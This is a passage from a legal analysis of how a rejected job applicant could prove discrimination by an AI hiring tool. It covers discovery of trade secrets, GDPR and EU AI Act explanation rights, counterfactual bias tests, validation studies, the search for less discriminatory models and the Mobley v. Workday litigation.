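The rejected applicant would probably find discovery easier than these defendants did. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Scoles, 2026) reviewed civil cases about algorithms and found that judges usually order production under a protective order. When judges refuse, they mostly do so because the person asking has not explained why the material matters. The review found only three requests refused as disproportionate since a 2015 change to the federal rules stressed proportionality, and one of those requests went back 20 years.

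A company has no absolute right to withhold trade secrets from a claimant. It must show that the information is a trade secret and that disclosure might harm it. The claimant must then show that she needs the information for her case, and the judge weighs her need against the harm. But Scoles notes that some civil courts, much like the California court in *Chubbs*, hesitate to order a company to disclose source code if it has already explained how its algorithm works.

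Scoles's review gives a better idea of the applicant's chances than the TrueAllele survey, because civil claimants have a general right to relevant evidence and criminal defendants usually have a narrower one. But many of the cases were disputes between businesses or concerned simple algorithms, and the review would not include claims that judges dismissed before discovery. Scoles thinks getting past dismissal is the harder part.

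The applicant therefore needs some evidence of her own. She could record how quickly the refusal came, look for other rejected applicants, read the developer's marketing material and, if the vacancy is still open, submit matched test applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge allowed a claim to continue partly because one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after the application. In *Huskey*, the case against State Farm, the claimants relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders.

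Even in discovery, a claimant may find that nobody admits to having the records she needs. Workday said that records of who applied and who advanced belonged to the employers that used its software. When the claimants subpoenaed the employers, the employers sent them back to Workday, whose servers held the records. Workday has also withheld its internal bias audits, arguing that they are confidential legal work because its lawyers directed them. If a judge accepts that argument, other companies will have a reason to do all their testing through lawyers.

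### A three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges who have to decide such disputes.

1. The judge compares what each side can already see. The request fails if the claimant could prove her case without it, or if she could not prove it even with everything the company has.
2. The judge compares the request with a baseline, which is the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the baseline's.
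3. The company may offer a substitute. The judge should accept it only if it serves the claimant's purpose equally well and does not lower the ratio of benefit to risk.

The condition in the second step is:

(benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access) ≥ (benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access)

The benefit of disclosure is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the harm disclosure could do to the company, weighted by its likelihood.

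Suppose the applicant has learned enough to reach discovery. She passes the first step because she could prove a disparity with the employer's records but not without them. For a similar case, Cen and colleagues suggest giving the claimant, as a baseline, permission to run the tool, information on how the employer uses it and possibly a sample of anonymised applications. The values below are invented.

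| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: running the tool, with settings and a sample | $60,000 | $20,000 | 3 |
| Results for the 1,000 applicants, by sex | $30,000 | $1,000 | 30 |
| The full model, with a 5% chance of a $40 million leak | $3 million | $2 million | 1.5 |
| The full model, with a 1% chance of the same leak | $3 million | $400,000 | 7.5 |

The claimant easily gets the results broken down by sex. Whether she gets the full model depends on whether the judge puts the chance of a leak at 5% or 1%. No judge could estimate that reliably, and the developer would supply much of the information about the possible losses.

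Another problem is that, under this definition of benefit, a model that was very expensive to train counts as very beneficial to the applicant, even if it would add little to her proof. Cen and colleagues expect requests for complete models to fail because the models add little evidence, but that prediction uses a different measure of benefit. They leave the chance of proving the claim out of the calculation because a judge cannot know it in advance, and they rely on the third step to prevent excessive disclosure.

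The baseline can also work against the claimant. Results by sex are arguably all she needs to reproduce the first part of a disparate impact claim. If the judge used them as the baseline, every other request would have to reach a ratio of 30, and her request to run the tool would fail because its ratio is only 3. Without running the tool, she would have trouble finding a less discriminatory alternative.

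The inequality is therefore more useful as a set of questions than as a calculation. The baseline is still useful because a request for it always passes the second step, so a company could dispute how much the claimant sees but could not use secrecy to leave her with nothing. The test does little for an applicant who has only a refusal email, though, because Cen and colleagues assume in their example that the claimant already has some evidence of a disparity.

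Cen and colleagues would let a company that refuses to reveal its system under any conditions accept an adverse inference instead. A federal judge in Texas took a comparable approach in 2017, after Houston's school district had used secret scores to decide which teachers to dismiss. He wrote that the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He relied on the constitutional right to fair procedures, which binds public bodies but not private employers.

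### The European right to an explanation

European claimants have less access to discovery, and the Court of Justice held in *Kelly* and *Meister* that EU discrimination law gives a rejected applicant no right to the employer's files. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, even if they don't suspect discrimination or file a lawsuit.

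The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment the phone company had relied on.

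The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and contest the result. A mathematical formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The company must give an adequate explanation even if the system is complex. It might do so by telling the person how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome.

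If the company says the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the claimant may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Under an American protective order, the claimant's own expert can usually examine the secret information. In the European procedure, the claimant may have to trust an official or judge who has seen more of the information than she has and may need an expert to understand it.

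This right fits the rejected applicant well because the tool refused her without any recruiter reading her application, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. She would have a weaker case if a recruiter had reviewed each rejection. But the Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and she could argue that a hiring score is similar. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment is too recent to bind British courts.

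### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, creates a second right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk systems, Annex III, includes tools that filter job applications, assess creditworthiness or help decide who gets public benefits.

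Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 covers decisions that are not fully automated, so the applicant could still make her request if a recruiter was involved. It applies only where EU law does not already give her the same right. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, which may know little about a tool it bought.

It is unclear whether a claimant can use Article 86 of the EU's AI Act yet. Most of the Act's rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems, and the amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For systems in Annex III, the regulation postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX,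 so it appears to have applied since August 2026.

An employer could reply that the postponed sections include the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, so no hiring tool is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that the legislators did not name Article 86 among the provisions they postponed. Her reading fits the wording better, but the employer's fits the purpose of the delay, which was to give companies more time. Until a court decides, she should rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

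### Do explanations provide group data?

Neither right entitles the applicant to the pass rates for men and women. An explanation covers her own data and result, so it could be complete and accurate without revealing that women passed less often.

The explanation could still help her indirectly. If the employer told her that she would have passed without a two-year gap in her employment, she would have the criterion she needs to rely on national statistics, as *Schuch-Ghannadan* allows. An explanation showing that she would have passed as a man would be strong evidence of direct discrimination.

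The employer chooses which explanation to give, though. An applicant with a low score might have passed with no employment gap, with two more years' experience or with a different degree, and all three explanations would be true. An employer that expected a lawsuit would probably mention the degree. The applicant could ask specifically about employment gaps, or compare her explanation with those of other rejected women, perhaps through a union or an equality organisation.

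She may also be unable to tell whether the explanation is true. In CK's case, the expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide the scores it had calculated for other people by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check its account. The Court of Justice did not give CK a right to this list. It left the Austrian court or authority to balance her interests against those of the other people. Such a list could show a disparity between men and women if it recorded their sex, but CK wanted it to check her own score, and a judge might reject a request made to look for discrimination.

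Getting evidence can also take too long. A company normally has a month to answer a GDPR request, but a dispute over the answer can last for years. An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025. Job discrimination claims often have to be filed within a few months.

### When the records are missing

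In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronic records that a company should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit. The rule applies only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and cannot replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is necessary to repair the harm. The judge can tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them.

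If the employer's system automatically deletes scores after 90 days, and the applicant complains on day 100, Rule 37(e) probably gives her no remedy for the lost scores. She should therefore write to the employer and the developer immediately and ask them to keep the tool's logs, its settings and the version that rejected her. Federal regulations separately require employers to keep job applications for a year, and to keep records relevant to a discrimination charge until the case ends.

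A judge can also order a company to stop deleting records. Almost a year after the first complaint, the newspapers suing OpenAI learned that the company had not been preserving its output logs. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep them from then on. Without such an order, routine deletion can defeat a claim. Canada's immigration department regularly deleted the spreadsheets its officers used, and the judge in *Mehrara* criticised the practice but did not order the department to change it.

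Some records that a claimant needs were never made. In a Connecticut case about CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening tool, the company had recorded race only for applicants whom it matched to a criminal record, so nobody could use its data to compare the rejection rates of all black and white applicants. Idaho's health department had never tested the accuracy of a program that set disabled people's care budgets, so there were no test results for the claimants to obtain, and the judge ordered regular testing. If nobody had a duty to make a record, a court has little reason to infer anything from its absence.

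The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 partly fill this gap in the United States. If an employer has not kept the required data on the effects of its selection procedures and employs fewer women than the labour market would suggest, federal agencies may infer that the procedures disadvantage women. This rule would disappear if the EEOC and the other agencies withdrew the guidelines.

An expert could sometimes reconstruct the figures. If the employer kept the applications but no record of the applicants' sex, the expert could make a good estimate from first names for most of the 1,000 people. If it kept the applications but not the results, the developer could run the applications through the same version of the tool.

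If nobody can reconstruct the records, the loss hurts the side that needed them to meet its burden of proof. The applicant needs the pass rates to make a prima facie case. The employer needs evidence that, in the United States, the tool predicts good work or, in a European direct discrimination claim, sex played no part in the decision. An employer that kept no records at all would probably win if the applicant had no other evidence, and would probably lose if she had enough to shift the burden.

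## What must the deployer prove in reply?

In an EU or UK direct discrimination claim, the deployer must prove that the protected characteristic played no part in its decision. American law requires only a lawful reason, although evidence that the characteristic played no part would help. In a disparate impact claim, the deployer must justify using a tool that passes one group less often. People disagree about how strong that justification must be and who should look for a fairer tool.

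Suppose the rejected applicant in the invented example has made a prima facie case, and the employer has kept the tool, its settings and the applications.

### Why leaving sex out of the data proves little

The employer will probably answer that the tool never received anyone's sex. That proves little, because other information can act as a proxy, revealing a person's sex or standing in for it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes how an internal recruiting tool at Amazon learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".

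In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a résumé without a name reveals about the candidate. They wrote 100 neutral résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants with the same qualifications by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women of four ethnic groups. Language models identified gender with F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.980, where 1 means no mistakes. Most of the information about gender came from hobbies and activities. Across 18 models, the variants associated with Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best.

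The researchers used stereotypes, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so real résumés probably reveal less about the applicant's sex. A model that can infer sex does not necessarily use it. But the study shows that deleting names and pronouns is not enough to prove that sex played no part.

The law treats some proxies as the characteristic itself. In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to anyone who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, because he would have got in free but for his sex.

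An employment gap is a much looser proxy for sex, since many women have no gap and some men have one. Penalising it would normally be indirect discrimination, which the employer can try to justify. A model that combines dozens of weak clues is harder to classify, because even its developer may not know whether it is in effect estimating the applicant's sex.

### What counterfactual tests can show

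A counterfactual test changes one fact about an applicant and checks whether the result changes. An expert could replace the applicant's name with a man's and run the tool again, without understanding how it works. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, connect such tests to the "but for" question that courts ask. They separate the direct effect of a characteristic from its indirect effects, which pass through other facts such as work history. In the invented case, the direct effect is:

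direct effect = (pass rate as men, with the women's records) − (pass rate as women, with the women's records)

Suppose the employer reruns the 400 women's applications under men's names, and 88 pass instead of 80. The pass rate rises from 20% to 22%, so the direct effect is two percentage points. The gap between men and women was ten points, so the other eight come from things the test left unchanged. These might be differences in experience, but they might also be employment gaps or membership of a women's rugby club.

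To test whether sex affected the decisions through the applicants' records, the expert would have to decide what the women's records would look like if they had been men, including whether a particular applicant would still have taken two years off. The model's outputs cannot show this. Binkyte and colleagues note that causal methods depend on explicit assumptions about which facts influence which. The two sides' experts could easily make different assumptions.

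Even changing only a person's name is an imperfect test. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely indicates only one attribute, so a different first name may also suggest a different age or social class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which only the applicants' names differed. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The test format also mattered, since whether the model rated or ranked applicants made about as much difference as the names did.

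The employer must also test the version of the model that rejected the applicant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer models.

An inconclusive test hurts whichever party bears the burden of persuasion. Suppose an employer tests its system on 1,000 applications under men's names and a different 1,000 under women's, and 30% of each group pass. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so the system could still have a modest bias. Testing the same applications under both sets of names would narrow the margin. In Europe the remaining doubt counts against the employer, and in an American disparate treatment case it counts against the applicant.

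If the tool is a language model, the employer might instead offer reasons the tool generated, but these are weak evidence. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave plausible explanations for biased answers but left out the real cause. In their own tests, asking a model to explain its choice did not consistently reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them.

Binkyte and colleagues also propose asking whether the result would have differed without the algorithm. If the employer's recruiters had previously passed 30% of men and 15% of women with similar applications, the tool's ten-point gap would be an improvement. The comparison could help a court decide how much harm the tool caused. It would not prove that sex played no part, since the tool could still discriminate, even if less than the recruiters did.

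### What a validation study measures

In a disparate impact claim, the employer can admit that the tool passes fewer women and argue that it selects good workers. The usual evidence is a validation study. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines, as the Office of Legal Counsel sets out, recognise three kinds of validity:

- **Criterion-related validity:** data show that scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of job performance.
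- **Content validity:** the procedure is a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist.
- **Construct validity:** the procedure measures a trait that matters for the job, such as attention to detail.

A tool that scores résumés would probably need criterion-related evidence. The employer could score the applications of people it had hired and calculate the correlation between those scores and their later job performance. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. But the employer has no performance records for the people it rejected. If it hired only high scorers, the study covers a narrow range of scores and may misstate how well the tool works on all applicants.

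The measure of performance can also be poor. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court found an employer's study of its hiring tests inadequate. The study compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of workers, which were based on a vague standard. It covered experienced white workers, although many of the applicants were younger, inexperienced and not white. An AI developer that trains a tool to imitate recruiters risks a similar mistake, because a strong match with recruiters' past choices does not show that they chose well.

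### Is a correlation enough?

A correlation with real job performance is much better evidence, but it may not justify the part of the tool that causes the disparity. Suppose the tool adds points for skill and deducts them for employment gaps. Skill has a correlation of 0.30 with performance, and gaps are unrelated to both. If gaps have half the weight of skill, the total score still has a correlation of 0.30 ÷ √(1 + 0.5²), or 0.27, with performance. The employer could truthfully say that its tool predicts performance, even though the penalty for gaps makes the predictions worse.

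Title VII requires a practice to be job related and also "consistent with business necessity". A correlation is mainly evidence of job relatedness. The law professor Gail Heriot, whom the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, says the guidelines also require the correlation to be strong enough to justify the disparity. She considers this too demanding, but without some such requirement a tiny correlation could excuse a large disparity.

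### Must the deployer explain its model?

Kim and Eisler think that opacity makes the employer's position worse at this stage, because the employer must explain why these features, with these weights, are necessary, and will struggle to do so if it cannot interpret its model. They expect this to encourage companies to use models they can interpret. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC under the previous administration, takes a similar view of the law's purpose in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writing that the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

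Kim and Eisler's argument is weaker than it seems. If a claimant can prove a disparity from a model's inputs and outputs without knowing how it works, as they say, an employer could use the same method to prove that high scorers do better work. Opacity is a bigger obstacle to proving content or construct validity, because the employer must know what the tool measures. Opacity would also make it hard to show that the penalty for employment gaps is necessary. So an employer with a good outcome study might justify an opaque tool, but an employer with only the developer's assurances should fail.

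The Office of Legal Counsel would require far less of employers, presuming that selection procedures are job related unless they are irrational. It argues that validation studies are expensive, that the typical employer cannot understand the guidelines, and that one popular manual on them is 192 pages long. It also objects that an employer often has to check its results by race to learn whether it needs a study.

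The complaint about cost is fair, especially for small employers. But the presumption would cover high school graduation requirements and aptitude tests much like those the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. The Office distinguishes *Griggs* by pointing to signs of intentional discrimination, including the company's introduction of its test on the day Title VII took effect, but the Court did not rest its decision on those signs.

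The presumption would especially favour employers who use opaque tools. A judge can at least consider why a driving job might require a clean driving record. With an opaque tool, the applicant would have to show that criteria she cannot see are irrational, so the employer would benefit from nobody knowing what they are.

### Equally accurate models with different disparities

An American employer that justifies its tool can still lose if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that such alternatives almost always exist when an algorithm produces a disparity. Developers can usually build many models that perform about equally well but make different mistakes, which is called model multiplicity.

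Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants, 180 men and 120 women, would do the job well. Each of these tools passes 260 people, 180 of them suitable, and makes the right decision about 800 applicants.

| | Men passed | Suitable men passed | Women passed | Suitable women passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's tool | 180 of 600 (30%) | 130 of 180 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 50 of 120 |
| Alternative | 156 of 600 (26%) | 108 of 180 | 104 of 400 (26%) | 72 of 120 |

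The employer gets the same number of suitable candidates from either tool, but its own tool misses 58% of the suitable women and 28% of the suitable men, while the alternative misses 40% of each.

The table shows that such a tool is arithmetically possible, but a developer must still find it. Black and colleagues accept that large reductions are not guaranteed. If the employer's tool made only ten mistakes, an equally accurate model could hardly change the pass rates. Developers also cannot know in advance which changes will help, and searching costs money.

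Black and colleagues' main practical example is Upstart, a lender that agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer black applicants than white ones. They report that it then tried every possible subset of the model's input features and found models with smaller disparities and comparable performance. This is encouraging, but the monitor had Upstart's cooperation, which a rejected applicant does not have.

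### Why American claimants must find the alternative

Some courts originally placed this burden on employers. In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held that an employer claiming business necessity had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose as well with less racial impact. Three other appeals courts followed it. In *Albemarle*, however, the Supreme Court remarked that once an employer had proved its test was job related, the claimant could still show that a less discriminatory test would serve. The Court did not need the point to decide the case, but lower courts made it the standard third step, and Congress adopted it in 1991.

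The federal housing department justified the same arrangement in 2013 by saying that it "does not require either party to prove a negative". An employer would find it hard to prove that no better tool exists anywhere. European law still requires the employer to prove that its means are appropriate and necessary, which includes showing that it had no practicable alternative.

In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) describe the difficulties a claimant can face under the American rule. Suppose she is challenging a tool that analyses written applications and video interviews. To build a comparable model, she needs a lot of computing power and training data. If she asks for the developer's data, or for the model so that she can modify it, the developer can object that they are trade secrets. She could point to a competitor's fairer product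 if one exists, but she would still need evidence that it works as well for this employer.

The courts have also not settled how effective the alternative must be. Some require it to be equally effective, while the EEOC has in the past suggested that "comparably effective" is enough. *Lorillard* allowed some extra administrative cost. If an alternative had to match the employer's tool exactly in accuracy and price, few claimants could prove that one exists.

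### Estimating a fairer model from small ones

Cen and colleagues propose requiring the claimant to prove that a fairer model could exist, but not to build one. They measure a model's loss, which is the error in its predictions, and its fairness gap, which is the difference between the average scores it gives two groups. The Pareto frontier is the curve showing the lowest loss achievable at each fairness gap. If the employer's model is far from this curve, a developer could have reduced its gap without increasing its loss, but if it is on the curve, reducing the gap will increase the loss.

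Finding the frontier directly would mean training many large models. The study derives a formula for estimating it from small ones:

lowest loss at a given gap ≈ C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + S(gap)

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training examples, and S is a function whose shape depends on three more constants. A larger model lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The claimant can therefore train small models to different balances of accuracy and fairness, estimate the seven constants, and insert the size of the employer's model into the formula. If the employer's model has a gap of 0.10, and the curve shows that a model of that size could reach the same loss with a gap of 0.04, she has evidence that the developer could have reduced the gap by 0.06.

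She would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data the developer used. Like the 2026 access test by Cen and colleagues, this does not require anyone to hand over the full model.

The researchers tested the formula on 10,000 invented records, each with 20 numerical features and a group label. They trained models of several sizes, giving fairness 100 different weights and repeating each run three times. One set of constants fit the frontiers for the different model sizes fairly well, even though the data violated one of the theory's assumptions.

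This is a promising start, but it would be vulnerable in court:

- **Number of models.** Seven is the minimum because the formula has seven unknown constants. The experiment used hundreds of models, although small ones are cheap to train.
- **Uncertainty.** Several sets of constants fitted the results, and the method gives no margin of error. The researchers did not test it on real hiring data or large models, and they varied the models' size but not the amount of data.
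- **Average scores.** A court would compare pass rates, and two groups with similar average scores can have different pass rates at a high cut-off.
- **Use of sex.** The theory allows a model to use group membership as an input. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores by sex, so the estimated frontier might include models that no employer could lawfully use.

The statute also requires that the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative, and an employer cannot adopt a point on a curve. Cen and colleagues recognise that a court might demand an actual model. They suggest that the estimate could at least support a request for the data or access needed to build one, which seems the more realistic use.

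### Should the deployer have to search?

Black and colleagues would require the employer to justify the model by showing that it serves a business need, defending the measure of performance, and proving that the employer made a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before using this one. The employer could produce records of the versions it tried and their pass rates. If it had rejected a fairer model, it would have to prove that business necessity required the choice. The claimant could still propose a model that the search had missed.

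Part of the argument is that developers already train many versions of a model and compare their accuracy, so comparing pass rates as well adds little work. An employer that bought its tool would have to get the records of these comparisons from the developer. The argument also relies on the word "necessity", since an employer hardly needs a model that rejects more women if an equally good one rejects fewer. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) adds that identifying an alternative helps future applicants, because a court can order a losing defendant to adopt it.

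The statutory objection is serious because the 1991 Act requires the claimant to demonstrate the alternative. Black and colleagues reply that the existence of alternatives can matter at both stages. The 1978 guidelines expect an employer to look for alternatives when it validates a test. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), about a strength test that excluded many women, a federal appeals court held that the employer had to show that other measures could not produce the same result. A duty to search reasonably also avoids the housing department's objection, since the employer would not have to prove that no alternative exists.

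Employers might worry that choosing a model because more women or black applicants pass is itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. But in *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to New Haven discarding the results of a test people had already taken. It said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Comparing models before anyone applies is closer to designing a test than to discarding results. The risk is lower still if the developer removes a penalty for something that does not predict performance.

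A search can also produce a false success, because an alternative may be less discriminatory only on the data used to find it, as Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas showed. With 600 men and 400 women, the gap in pass rates has a standard deviation of nearly three percentage points from chance alone, so the best-looking of many models may owe part of its advantage to luck. The developer should therefore test its choice on fresh applications. Cen and colleagues report that Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas also showed that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But a duty to make a reasonable search doesn't require the developer to find the best possible model.

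The duty also would not remove the need for outside checks. A company could define good performance so narrowly that no alternative qualifies, or compare only a few nearly identical models. Black and colleagues want courts to examine both the definition and the search. Cen and colleagues want claimants to be able to test for themselves whether a fairer model exists, even if the burden of proof moves, because claimants would otherwise have to trust the developer's account.

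## Who answers for the system, its deployer or its developer?

A deployer has to answer for the decisions it makes with a tool, even one it bought from someone else. The law is less settled on whether the developer must answer too. In the United States, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* has let job applicants sue a developer directly, but no court has decided whether the developer's software discriminates. Under EU data protection law, a company that only supplies a score can be responsible for the resulting decision.

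### What each company can prove

In the invented case, the employer can calculate the two pass rates, but it doesn't know whether the model or its own settings caused the gap between them. The developer has the model but may never have looked at who applied to this employer.

Suppose the employer had set the tool to give extra weight to continuous recent experience, an option the developer offers every customer. An expert reruns the 1,000 applications with the default settings, keeping the number of passes at 260.

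| Settings | Men who passed | Women who passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's | 180 of 600 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Default | 162 of 600 (27%) | 98 of 400 (24.5%) | 0.91 |

The 2.5-point gap under the default settings is small enough to be chance, so most of the disparity comes from the employer's choice of settings. With a different model, the default settings might have produced nearly all of it. The expert cannot tell which of these happened without the model, the settings and the applications. To run this test, the developer needs the employer's applications, and the employer needs the developer to supply the version of the tool that the employer used.

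If the rejected applicant sues the employer, she doesn't have to show whether the employer or the developer caused the gap, because she is challenging the employer's use of the tool, including its settings. If she sues the developer, she has to prove that something the developer did caused the gap.

### Mobley's claims against Workday

Derek Mobley is black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One was a post at Hewlett Packard whose requirements allegedly matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. In 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

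Employers use Workday's platform to collect and process job applications. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match on a scale that includes "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". Workday says its customers can turn its AI features off or ignore them.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" Mobley considered discriminatory. Lin allowed him to try again, and in July 2024 she let his disparate impact claims continue.

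Federal employment discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program performs that function. She contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet company, which has no part in the choice when an employer uses its spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then rejects everyone over 40.

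In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor whose hiring tool rejects everyone who attended a historically black college. The vendor knows this, but the employers using the tool do not. The lawyer accepted that an employer could not be sued for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be.

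That gap is narrower in disparate impact claims, where an employer's ignorance is no defence. Mobley could have sued the employers, but that would have taken more than 100 cases, each with a single rejection as evidence.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

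Mobley had no pass rates to offer, but Lin had to take his allegations as true at this stage of the case. She accepted that more than 100 rejections by employers in many industries, combined with his allegations about biased training data, made a disparity plausible. The strength of the rejections as evidence depends on the stage of hiring at which they happened. If each job had 100 equally good applicants, a fair process would reject the same person 100 times in a row about 37% of the time. If a fair screen passed 30% of applicants, 100 independent failures would be practically impossible. But the failures may not be independent, because a tool that marks down something in a résumé for a lawful reason will do so every time.

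### A collective action against one developer

In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which similar claimants can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period. By April 2026 the case had "thousands" of plaintiffs, according to *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026).

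Workday objected that each employer decides whether and how to use the AI features. Lin answered that the recommendation system was a "unified policy", and that whether it disadvantages people over 40 can be decided for the whole group, even if the effect varies from one employer to another. Members don't have to show that they were qualified, because the injury they allege is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications may matter later, if they seek damages.

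Lin left out applicants whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen, because Workday would then be no different from the spreadsheet company. This line will be hard to draw in some cases, such as the invented one, where the employer chose how much weight to give recent experience and the developer's model determined who had enough of it.

Workday also wanted the claimants' burden at this early stage to rise with the amount of discovery already completed. Lin's order rejected this, partly because a defendant could then hold back important documents until after the ruling. Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that the group's members were in a similar position. Workday can challenge the collective again, on fuller evidence, after discovery.

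### What is still undecided

In January 2026 Workday argued that Lin should follow the two federal appeals courts that do not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims about age. She allowed the claim. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, because doing so would not end the case any sooner (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). Workday could still raise it on appeal after a final judgment.

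On June 22, 2026, Lin let claims under California law proceed, rejecting two of Workday's arguments (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Workday argued that the state's law did not reach applicants and jobs outside California, but the claimants alleged that it designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Workday also argued that its liability had to depend on its customers' liability, but Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an employer's agent answers directly for its own conduct.

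The second point reduces what the claimants must prove, because under *Raines* Mobley doesn't have to identify an employer that discriminated. In 2024 Lin dismissed a different California claim, that Workday had helped its customers discriminate, because Mobley had not identified any such employer.

Workday says that the allegations are false and that its tools look only at job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* reports that Workday has since answered a fourth amended complaint and denied all liability. No ruling on whether it discriminated appears to have followed by early December. Lin has decided that the claimants' account, if true, could make Workday liable, but she has not found that the tools disadvantage anyone or that Workday does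 what the complaint alleges.

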